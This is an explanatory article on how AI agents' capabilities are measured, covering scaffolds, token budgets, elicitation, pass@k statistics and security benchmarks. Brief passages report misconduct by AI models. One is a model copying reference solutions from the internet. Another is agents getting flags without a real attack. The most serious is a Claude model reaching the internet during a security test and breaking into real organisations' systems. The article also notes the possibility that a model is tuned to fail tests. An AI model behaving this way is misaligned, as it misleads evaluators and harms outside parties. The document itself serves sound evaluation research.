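# Open-ended agent runs and structured tasks as measures of AI capability

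## Structured tasks, open-ended runs and what elicitation means

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line or a browser, reading the result of each step before taking the next. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test agents to find out what they can do, and the results help determine what safeguards a model needs. Most tests are structured tasks, in which the tester specifies a goal, prepares an environment and fixes the grading method in advance. In an open-ended run, the agent gets a broad goal and chooses its own targets, steps and stopping point. The same model can look quite different in the two kinds of test.

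Computer security offers examples of both. In 2025 the security companies Wiz and Irregular built ten lab websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real breach. As they explain in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the agent got the address of one site and had to find and exploit its weakness to retrieve a "flag", a unique secret string. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. A human tester had already solved every challenge, so each was known to be solvable, and retrieving the flag proved that the agent had succeeded.

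In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview there, and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Nobody had planted a flaw for it to find. The agent could finish by reporting a flaw, with evidence, or by reporting that there was none. Anthropic wanted zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, partly because a model that reproduces a known flaw may be remembering it from its training data. Mythos Preview also scored so near the maximum on most of the company's security benchmarks that they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

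### What the instruction says and what the scaffold does

Anthropic's researchers gave the agent a one-paragraph request, but they added steps before and after it. They first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then launched many copies of the agent, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated files. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

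This machinery is a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop, which many papers call a harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the model's tool calls, handles errors, compresses the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and eventually stops the run. The paper writes the agent's state at step *t* as *s*, which includes everything that has happened so far. The model reads only *c(s)*, the part of the state that the scaffold gives it, and bases its next action on that. It retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold feeds back in.

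Separately, tasks differ in how much their instructions specify. An instruction can fix the target (the system or problem to work on), prescribe a method, and come with a success signal, which shows the agent or the grader beyond doubt that the goal has been reached. A tester can remove any of these and keep the others. In a variant of their test, Wiz and Irregular removed the target by pointing agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without naming a site, but kept the flags as a success signal.

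Instruction and scaffold vary independently, so all four combinations occur. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested two of them on the same questions from GAIA, a set of 466 automatically scored general-assistant tasks that call for web browsing, file reading and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Claude Plays Pokemon, a 2025 livestream in which Anthropic set a model to play a video game, is the nearest public case of a minimal instruction with little scaffolding. A minimal instruction states the goal in a sentence or a paragraph and gives no method or hints. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe the livestream's scaffolding as minimal in the essay *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

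| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Specified goal, fixed answer** | GAIA question, one model in a plain loop (Starace) | The same question, split among planner, actor and rater (Starace) |
| **Minimal instruction** | Claude Plays Pokemon (Kapoor and colleagues) | Search for unknown flaws, with file ranking, parallel copies and a checking agent (Carlini and colleagues) |

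The two axes are not completely separate. In the Anthropic search, the scaffold supplied some of what the prompt left out. Each copy of the agent started from an assigned file, so it did not have to decide where in a large project to look. The researchers also concentrated on memory errors, for which standard tools give an almost perfect success signal; all 112 such reports that an earlier Claude model had sent to the makers of the Firefox browser proved genuine. Carlini and colleagues call their scaffold simple, and it is, in the sense that it does not tell the model how to find a flaw. But a short prompt is weak evidence that an agent had little help, because the surrounding software may also supply the target and the success signal.

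A more elaborate scaffold does not necessarily get more out of a model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on software-repair tasks and finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness. A minimal scaffold with well-chosen basic operations scored close to full-featured frameworks.

### What a score belongs to

Leaderboards usually print one number for each model on each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues object that the number depends on both the model *M* and the scaffold *H*, and they write it as *B(M, H)*. They cite one model that scored 45.9% on a software benchmark under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under another. Testers can rank models fairly by using the same scaffold for all of them, but the ranking then applies only to that scaffold. Starace calls single-scaffold results "scaffold-conditional estimates", which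 seems the right way to read them.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds when the goal is to measure the underlying model. If the test is meant to measure the system people will use, the scaffold is part of that system.

Besides the scaffold, elicitation includes the instruction, for the reasons above, and the token budget. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during a run, and it measures the computing allowed. An agent that runs out of budget on the way to a solution scores zero, the same as an agent that had no idea what to do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit evaluator keeps its measurements, therefore lists a check after each batch of runs on whether the model had enough tokens.

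The choice of grader also matters. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert human graders, but many published results come from a version graded by a language model. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this moves the same tasks from one type of evaluation to another. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

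Many of the best-known figures for AI progress are combinations of this sort, and METR's time horizon is the most cited. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, so that the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

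P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))),

where *a* and *b* are constants for that agent. The probability equals one half where *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the 50% time horizon is exp(*a*/*b*).

The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

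Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

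METR built the suite behind these figures from structured tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. By May 2026, it considered measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. In November 2026, it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

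### Elicitation and its gap

If the setup affects the score, testers who want to know the most a model can do have to improve the setup, a process called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, all applied after a model's main training: better prompts, access to tools, an agent scaffold, picking the best of several attempts, and groups of model copies that criticise one another.

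The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. A single test can't measure this gap, because nobody has yet produced the better performance. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, refers to numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. The gap also depends on who is using the model. The UK institute says that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, so the relevant gap is smaller for a lone amateur than for a well-funded team.

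The gap matters because safety decisions can depend on the scores. AI developers have written safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one threshold in Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

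An evaluator needs a convincing demonstration to show that a model has a dangerous capability. To rule the capability out, the evaluator needs both a failed test and an argument that nobody with relevant means would get much more from the model than the evaluator did.

### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR published an early set of guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of that enhancement. METR gives three reasons for not simply testing the model as it stands: thieves or insiders might fine-tune it, users of a widely available model will try many prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test.

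The procedure depends on sorting failures. "Spurious" bottlenecks can lower a score a great deal but have little to do with ability, and a small fix would remove them on nearly any task. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, a software bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, and an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. "Real" bottlenecks have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or cannot use information from earlier in the run. METR adds a third class, "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget, though the same care might have helped it succeed on a different task.

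Evaluators first improve the prompts, training and scaffold on a development set of tasks, then run the agent on a separate test set. If a spurious failure occurs during the test, they fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures that persist after an honest effort on the development set count as failures. Evaluators may either patch tradeoffs during the test or attempt a general fix beforehand and accept what remains. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

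METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the classes of failure are natural ones, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. It was still using the core of the method in 2026, when it chose and adjusted a scaffold on a small development set, corrected spurious failures there, and then ran each task in the larger test set six times.

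The guidelines fit structured tasks better than open-ended runs. METR lists ambiguous instructions among the bugs that evaluators should fix, where the grader marks an agent down for adopting a reasonable reading. In an open-ended run, the instruction is ambiguous on purpose, and the tester wants to see, among other things, how the agent interprets it. If an agent spends its budget on an unpromising target, the 2024 scheme gives no firm way to tell whether the agent has a real limitation or just needed one more sentence in the prompt.

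### From benchmark to open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues instead focus on tests with little structure, which they call open-world evaluations. These are long, messy, realistic tasks that testers run once or a few times and judge mainly by reading the agent's logs. They place these evaluations at the far end of a gradient. It starts with single questions and answers, followed by open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and agent benchmarks with some log analysis, which is where they place METR's time horizon.

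Five dimensions place an evaluation on that gradient. *Openness* is whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms or stays in a sandbox. *Complexity and duration* separates work that would take a person days or weeks, over many interdependent steps, from work that would take minutes or hours. The *number of tasks* is either one or a handful, few enough to inspect closely, or a large suite. *Human intervention* is whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The *method of evaluation* is either a close reading of what the agent did or a single aggregate number. The classification depends on the overall pattern rather than any single dimension.

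The fourth dimension is another form of METR's spurious bottleneck. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks cannot have a person on hand to solve each CAPTCHA, so an agent that could otherwise have done the task fails. With one task, someone can clear the obstacle and record the intervention, as Kapoor and colleagues did when their agent published an iPhone app. But such help can make it hard to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and with so few runs, chance variation may exceed the difference between two models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore do not use open-world evaluations to rank models, and they recommend that testers who can afford it report measures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

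By these criteria, the Wiz and Irregular challenges are clearly near the benchmark end. The Anthropic search is harder to place because it examined real software and relied on human experts to validate many of the reports, but ran repeatedly in sealed containers with almost no intervention after the first prompt.

"Open-world" describes how testers stage and judge an evaluation, while "open-ended" describes how much the agent has to decide for itself. Kapoor and colleagues count a project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C as an open-world evaluation. The agents worked in a sandbox, and their goal was about as well specified as software goals get, with standard test suites to check against. The project qualifies as open-world because it was one long task, people could intervene in it, and they assessed it by examining the work.

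## Experiments on how much a test setup hides

The direct way to measure what a test setup hides is to rerun the test with the same model in a different setup. METR did this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4, on 195 tasks ranging from programming puzzles to server repairs and questions requiring web research. It compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, with the effect of METR's own work on the agent. In the same basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model completed about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release about 30%, a gain that METR put at 26 percentage points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 had a similar effect.

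METR then added tools, reworked the prompts and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, further work does not easily make it dramatically more capable.

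The first gain is probably inflated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The second may be small because METR could adjust the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and left several obvious techniques untried. A poor scaffold can also hide ability. Two open-source scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

One of the 2024 results now looks outdated. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget seemed unlikely to help much.

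### Token budgets

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, after joint work with Irregular, that token budgets began to matter much more with the models of November 2025. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private security tasks. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, while newer ones kept solving more tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. The runs were still affordable, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

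In a later study, *More compute, more capability*, AISI looked at which tasks a small budget cuts off. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own CTF tasks, found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one, and compared that with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law. A task that takes a person time *t* needs about

*N*(*t*) = *c* · *t*^α

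tokens, where *c* is a constant and α lies between about 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. Because AISI used the cheapest success for each task, wasteful runs can't be the whole explanation.

If the tester sets a limit of *B* tokens, the agent can fully attempt short tasks, but any task longer than about (*B*/*c*)^(1/α) counts as a failure however able the agent is. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Results scatter widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and security work.

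Time horizons depend on success at long tasks, so they rise with the token budget. AISI defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual definition. On AISI's CTF tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the best models, AISI estimates a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14.

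These are six- and sevenfold increases from a twentyfold larger budget. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict an increase of at least twentyfold. So the small budget hid much of what the agents could do, but agents also fail long tasks for other reasons.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models get more out of extra tokens, so AISI's trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons double every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months.

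### Retries, feedback and reasoning effort

An AI model can use more compute for a longer run, more chances to answer, or several separate runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares these uses across up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five benchmarks in the same simple ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those runs, the system told the model after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other five it told the model only that the answer had been saved.

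| Benchmark | Budget raised above the usual limit | Repeated submissions | Same total budget split over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |

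The figures are average gains in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench figure, which uses that benchmark's own scale. The FrontierMath results are based on only 12 tasks, so each task counts for more than 8 points.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are consistent with AISI's report that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. Published tests already allow up to about 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so their scores include most of the gain that AISI measured. How much a token budget limits scores depends on the benchmark, and a tester can only find out by raising the budget.

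Telling agents whether their answers were right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the smaller gain comes partly from generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who couldn't tell which answer was better would not get the full benefit.

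They also recorded how unsuccessful runs ended, which helps to distinguish agents that used up their token budget from agents that had no new ideas. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback stopped because the agent kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third used up the budget. A larger budget could plausibly help some of those TerminalBench runs succeed, but it would do little for an agent that is repeating itself.

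More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000. They compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

As evidence against larger budgets, this is weaker than it looks. The count includes ties, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call. Also, a reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts, not how long it may keep working.

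### Do elaborate scaffolds still help?

Experiments on recent models give conflicting results about how much the scaffold matters. Starace found one of the largest effects. In the GAIA experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the plain ReAct loop and 84% in the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

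The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes runs disrupted by a provider's software error, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace also switched reasoning off for every model. Most importantly, the ReAct agent had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. A third scaffold, with the same tools as the planner-actor-rater design but a simpler structure, helped Opus about as much, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

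The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has even larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite its results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software repairs in a scaffold designed for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% in the first and 12% in the second. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use the same leaderboard to argue that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

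Scaffolds can also change which model comes out ahead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reanalyses the leaderboard's data by splitting the variation in scores into parts. Let σ²_M be the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, and σ²_MA the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better. With *n* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

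σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / *n*).

The number of tasks doesn't appear in this expression, so only more scaffolds can reduce this error. More tasks reduce other errors, but on the leaderboard's benchmarks, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effects were much smaller in other experiments. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares METR's own general scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product did detectably better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its time horizon.

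METR's test bears on a public dispute. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it by testing models in its own software. A reply from METR's side points out that METR has tested both products. The two positions are partly compatible, because a product could help its users a great deal without improving an unattended run. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's agents work alone.

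*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly small effects across three open-weight models, three scaffolds and 642 software tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for one model and 1.7 for another, but by 7.5 for the weakest, Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and even the model explained only 2.7%. Most of the variation came from differences between tasks and chance differences between runs. Two of the three models also solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise their scores.

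The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects published software-repair scores that are hard to interpret for the same reason. Changing the scaffold shifts the score by 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The newer models may need less help from the scaffold, or their scores may be closer to the maximum.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, avoided that problem by using harder tasks. They chose 30 web security challenges from a public benchmark whose makers have not released solutions, and built three agents on GPT-5. The first worked alone, the second had an evaluator that reviewed each action, and the third had both an evaluator and a planner. All three solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once in three attempts. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, also solved 19.

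The extra structure did improve consistency. The single agent succeeded in 45 of 90 runs, the second design in 50 and the third in 53, while the average cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59. The tie understates Claude Code's relative performance, because Claude Code had only one attempt at each challenge and the others had three.

Small comparisons can exaggerate all these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 0.267, or four tasks. Chance variation in single trials was about two tasks.

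Equal scores can also hide different behaviour. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.6 had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. It took answers from images of figures in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 31% of runs in another scaffold.

A scaffold seems to matter most when it supplies something the agent lacked, such as a suitable tool or room to keep working. Dividing the same work among more roles helps recent models less, and the benefit is often better reliability or lower cost. The leaderboard's large gaps don't fully fit this pattern, because its general-purpose scaffold did have general tools. A tester still can't assume that a model will do equally well in any competent scaffold.

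### What failed runs contain

Koyalwar's August 2026 audit, *Watching Agents Work*, tested agents on 54 web targets. The agents had a minimal instruction, essentially to hack the website, and no source code or hints. Koyalwar read the logs of failed runs to tell near misses from hopeless attempts. Koyalwar works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, so this is a vendor's study, and the written account omits the underlying data, which Koyalwar left for a conference talk.

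Koyalwar examined 54 failed runs by hand (there were also 54 targets, by coincidence). In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not finish. Only one run clearly failed because the agent did not find the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack but then made a small formatting error. Another read the correct server name in a file but sent its requests to the wrong server 24 times.

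Some of these agents may have lacked the skill to carry out the last step, while others might have managed it on another attempt or with more turns. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating these cases, but the results differed by a factor of about five. Koyalwar therefore treats the solve rates as lower bounds.

Bouchari and colleagues found a different pattern from Koyalwar's audit. Their best agent failed to solve 11 challenges, and in seven of them its planner never identified the flaw. In the other four, the planner was right but the attack failed. Three of those four required a web browser, which the agent did not have. METR's 2024 term for this is a spurious bottleneck, and a tester who looked only at the score would have mistaken it for a lack of skill. Bouchari's GPT-5 agents were older than many of the models in Koyalwar's audit, and the targets were different. Either could explain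 the contrast between the two studies.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs from three benchmarks for problems with the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents had met at least one such problem in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. They would have failed some of those tasks anyway, so 40% is not an estimate of how many failures the environment caused.

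### What successes and failures can prove

Even with a perfect setup, chance affects the result. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of succeeding at a task in each run, and the runs are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each run has a 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A tester who runs the task once will therefore probably see a failure, even though someone who can make five attempts and recognise a success will probably get one.

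The formula applies to one task at a time and can mislead when *p* is an average over a benchmark. The single agent in Bouchari and colleagues' experiment succeeded in half of its runs. With an even chance at every challenge, it would have solved about 26 of the 30 in three attempts each. It solved 19, because it succeeded every time on 12 challenges and never on 11. Retries only help with tasks that an agent can sometimes solve in that setup.

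Now take a task on which the agent has failed ten times out of ten. The highest success rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the *p* for which ten straight failures have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The true rate could therefore be as high as 26%. At that rate, another ten runs would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% takes 59 runs without a success, and bringing it down to 1% takes 299. Few evaluators repeat long, expensive tasks that often.

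This calculation accounts only for chance. If the agent has no browser, it will fail a task that needs one however many times it tries. The 299 failures would then establish a low success rate for the agent without a browser, but would not show what the model could do with one.

Successes can also be misread, so they need checking. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solutions from the internet on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With internet copying blocked, only 237 of the solutions held up. In Koyalwar's audit, about half of the successful runs departed from the intended route, which may still demonstrate skill. In six challenges, however, agents got the flag without any real attack, which does not demonstrate skill.

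A genuine success also does not show that a model is reliable. At the same confidence level, one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 0.5%. Even that rate may be high enough to matter for some dangers, because an attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only once.

A test measures a model in one setup, but the question for safety is usually what the model could do in the best setup that someone might plausibly build. One checked success in any such setup proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, however often it fails elsewhere. A failure shows only how the model did in one setup, with one budget and one set of tools. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test enough times to rule out bad luck before arguing that nobody else could get much more out of the model.

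## What capture-the-flag challenges and other security benchmarks measure

A CTF challenge guarantees that there is a flaw to find and specifies which system to attack. Retrieving the flag proves that the agent has succeeded. People who look for flaws in real software usually have none of these advantages.

Knowing that a flaw exists matters most when a search comes up empty. Suppose a program contains a flaw with probability π, and a thorough search finds an existing flaw with probability *d*. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the program contains a flaw is

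π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*).

If a program has a 5% chance of containing a vulnerability, and a search would find an existing one half the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 2.6%, and it may be sensible to move on to another program. A CTF challenge is certain to contain a vulnerability, so the chance stays at 100% however many searches fail, and it makes sense to keep looking until the budget runs out. A CTF score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent can judge when to give up.

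The flag also removes the need to judge findings, since a CTF challenge isn't finished until the agent has it. An agent reviewing real code has to decide whether something suspicious is a flaw and whether it is serious enough to report. Real attackers also have to choose their targets and avoid detection, and defenders have to repair flaws without breaking anything else. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, adds that an attacker must both find a flaw and build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Most security benchmarks measure exploit-building, and almost none cleanly measures the ability to find flaws.

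The test environment determines whether a model can attack systems beyond a challenge's intended target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and broke into organisations' real systems.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024, in areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. For each challenge, the agent gets a short description, the starting files and, if there is one, the address of a server to attack. One instruction is just to capture the flag at a given address. The grader awards 1 if the agent produces the flag and 0 otherwise. Each challenge has a solution script that proves it can be solved.

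Cybench takes its challenges from real competitions, so the time the first human team took to solve each one provides an outside measure of difficulty. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving 17.5% of the challenges. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

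Agents had one attempt of at most 15 steps and kept only the last three steps in memory, which was restrictive by later standards. In a second mode, Zhang, Perry and colleagues split each challenge into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview could often manage parts of an attack that it could not complete. It answered about 47% of these questions correctly but solved only 10% of the challenges unaided.

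Within two years, the best models solved every challenge they were given. *Section 3*, a summary of the security chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists perfect scores for both that model and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges because its infrastructure could not support the rest.

### Known flaws in real software

CTF challenges usually involve small programs written for the purpose. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) instead uses 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects. The typical project has almost 390,000 lines of code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found the flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for errors. The developers had since fixed them.

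In the main task, the agent gets a program's code from before a flaw was repaired and a description, typically about 24 words long, of the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, known as a proof of concept. It can try out inputs and see how the program responds. The grader then runs the final input on the versions from before and after the repair. If only the old version fails, the agent has reproduced the described flaw. If the repaired version fails too, the agent has found either another flaw or an incomplete repair, which also counts as a success.

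CyberGym also has a harder setting in which the agent gets only the code, and two easier ones that add a record of the crash or the repair. Without the description, agents reproduced far fewer of the intended flaws but found slightly more that the repair had not removed. Wang and colleagues still chose the version with a description as their main test because open-ended discovery is hard to score. Fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours for each program, which for 1,507 tasks would take about 124 years of running time per model.

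The best combination of model and scaffold in the 2025 paper reproduced 11.9% of the flaws, and nine models together reproduced 18.6%. Scores then rose to 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*. Part of the increase may come from more generous setups. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning for almost every model, although reasoning added 2 to 3 points for the two models they tested it on. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's runs also ended unsuccessfully near the 100-step limit.

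### Building a working exploit

An input that makes a program fail is often of little use to an attacker. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether an agent can turn a flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench has 41 environments, each containing a publicly catalogued flaw, and records which of 16 capabilities the agent achieves. Anthropic reports that every model it compared could trigger the flaws, so the models differed in how far they got beyond triggering them.

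In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Either score alone would give a very different impression of the model than the other. The two benchmarks are also easy to confuse because their names are similar, and Fortune (2026) corrected an article that had attributed the perfect score to ExploitGym.

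Progress on ExploitGym has also been uneven. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 25.95% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised security work. Astra scores only about 3 points higher than this specialised version of an earlier model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, its closest counterpart to Astra that month, scored well above its general-purpose Opus 5 on both exploit benchmarks.

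### Finding the flaw as well

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the search for flaws, which the first CyberGym mostly left out. It has 920 past flaws from 139 projects. The agent gets the code and the tools to build and run it, but no description of the flaw. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code.

The grader first checks that the agent's input makes the original program fail, then that its repair stops that failure, and then that the developers' own tests still pass. An agent that passes all three checks succeeds. A fourth check, which doesn't affect success, shows whether the repair also fixes the flaw that the benchmark was built around. In a separate, easier test, the agent gets the triggering input and the crash record and only has to make the repair.

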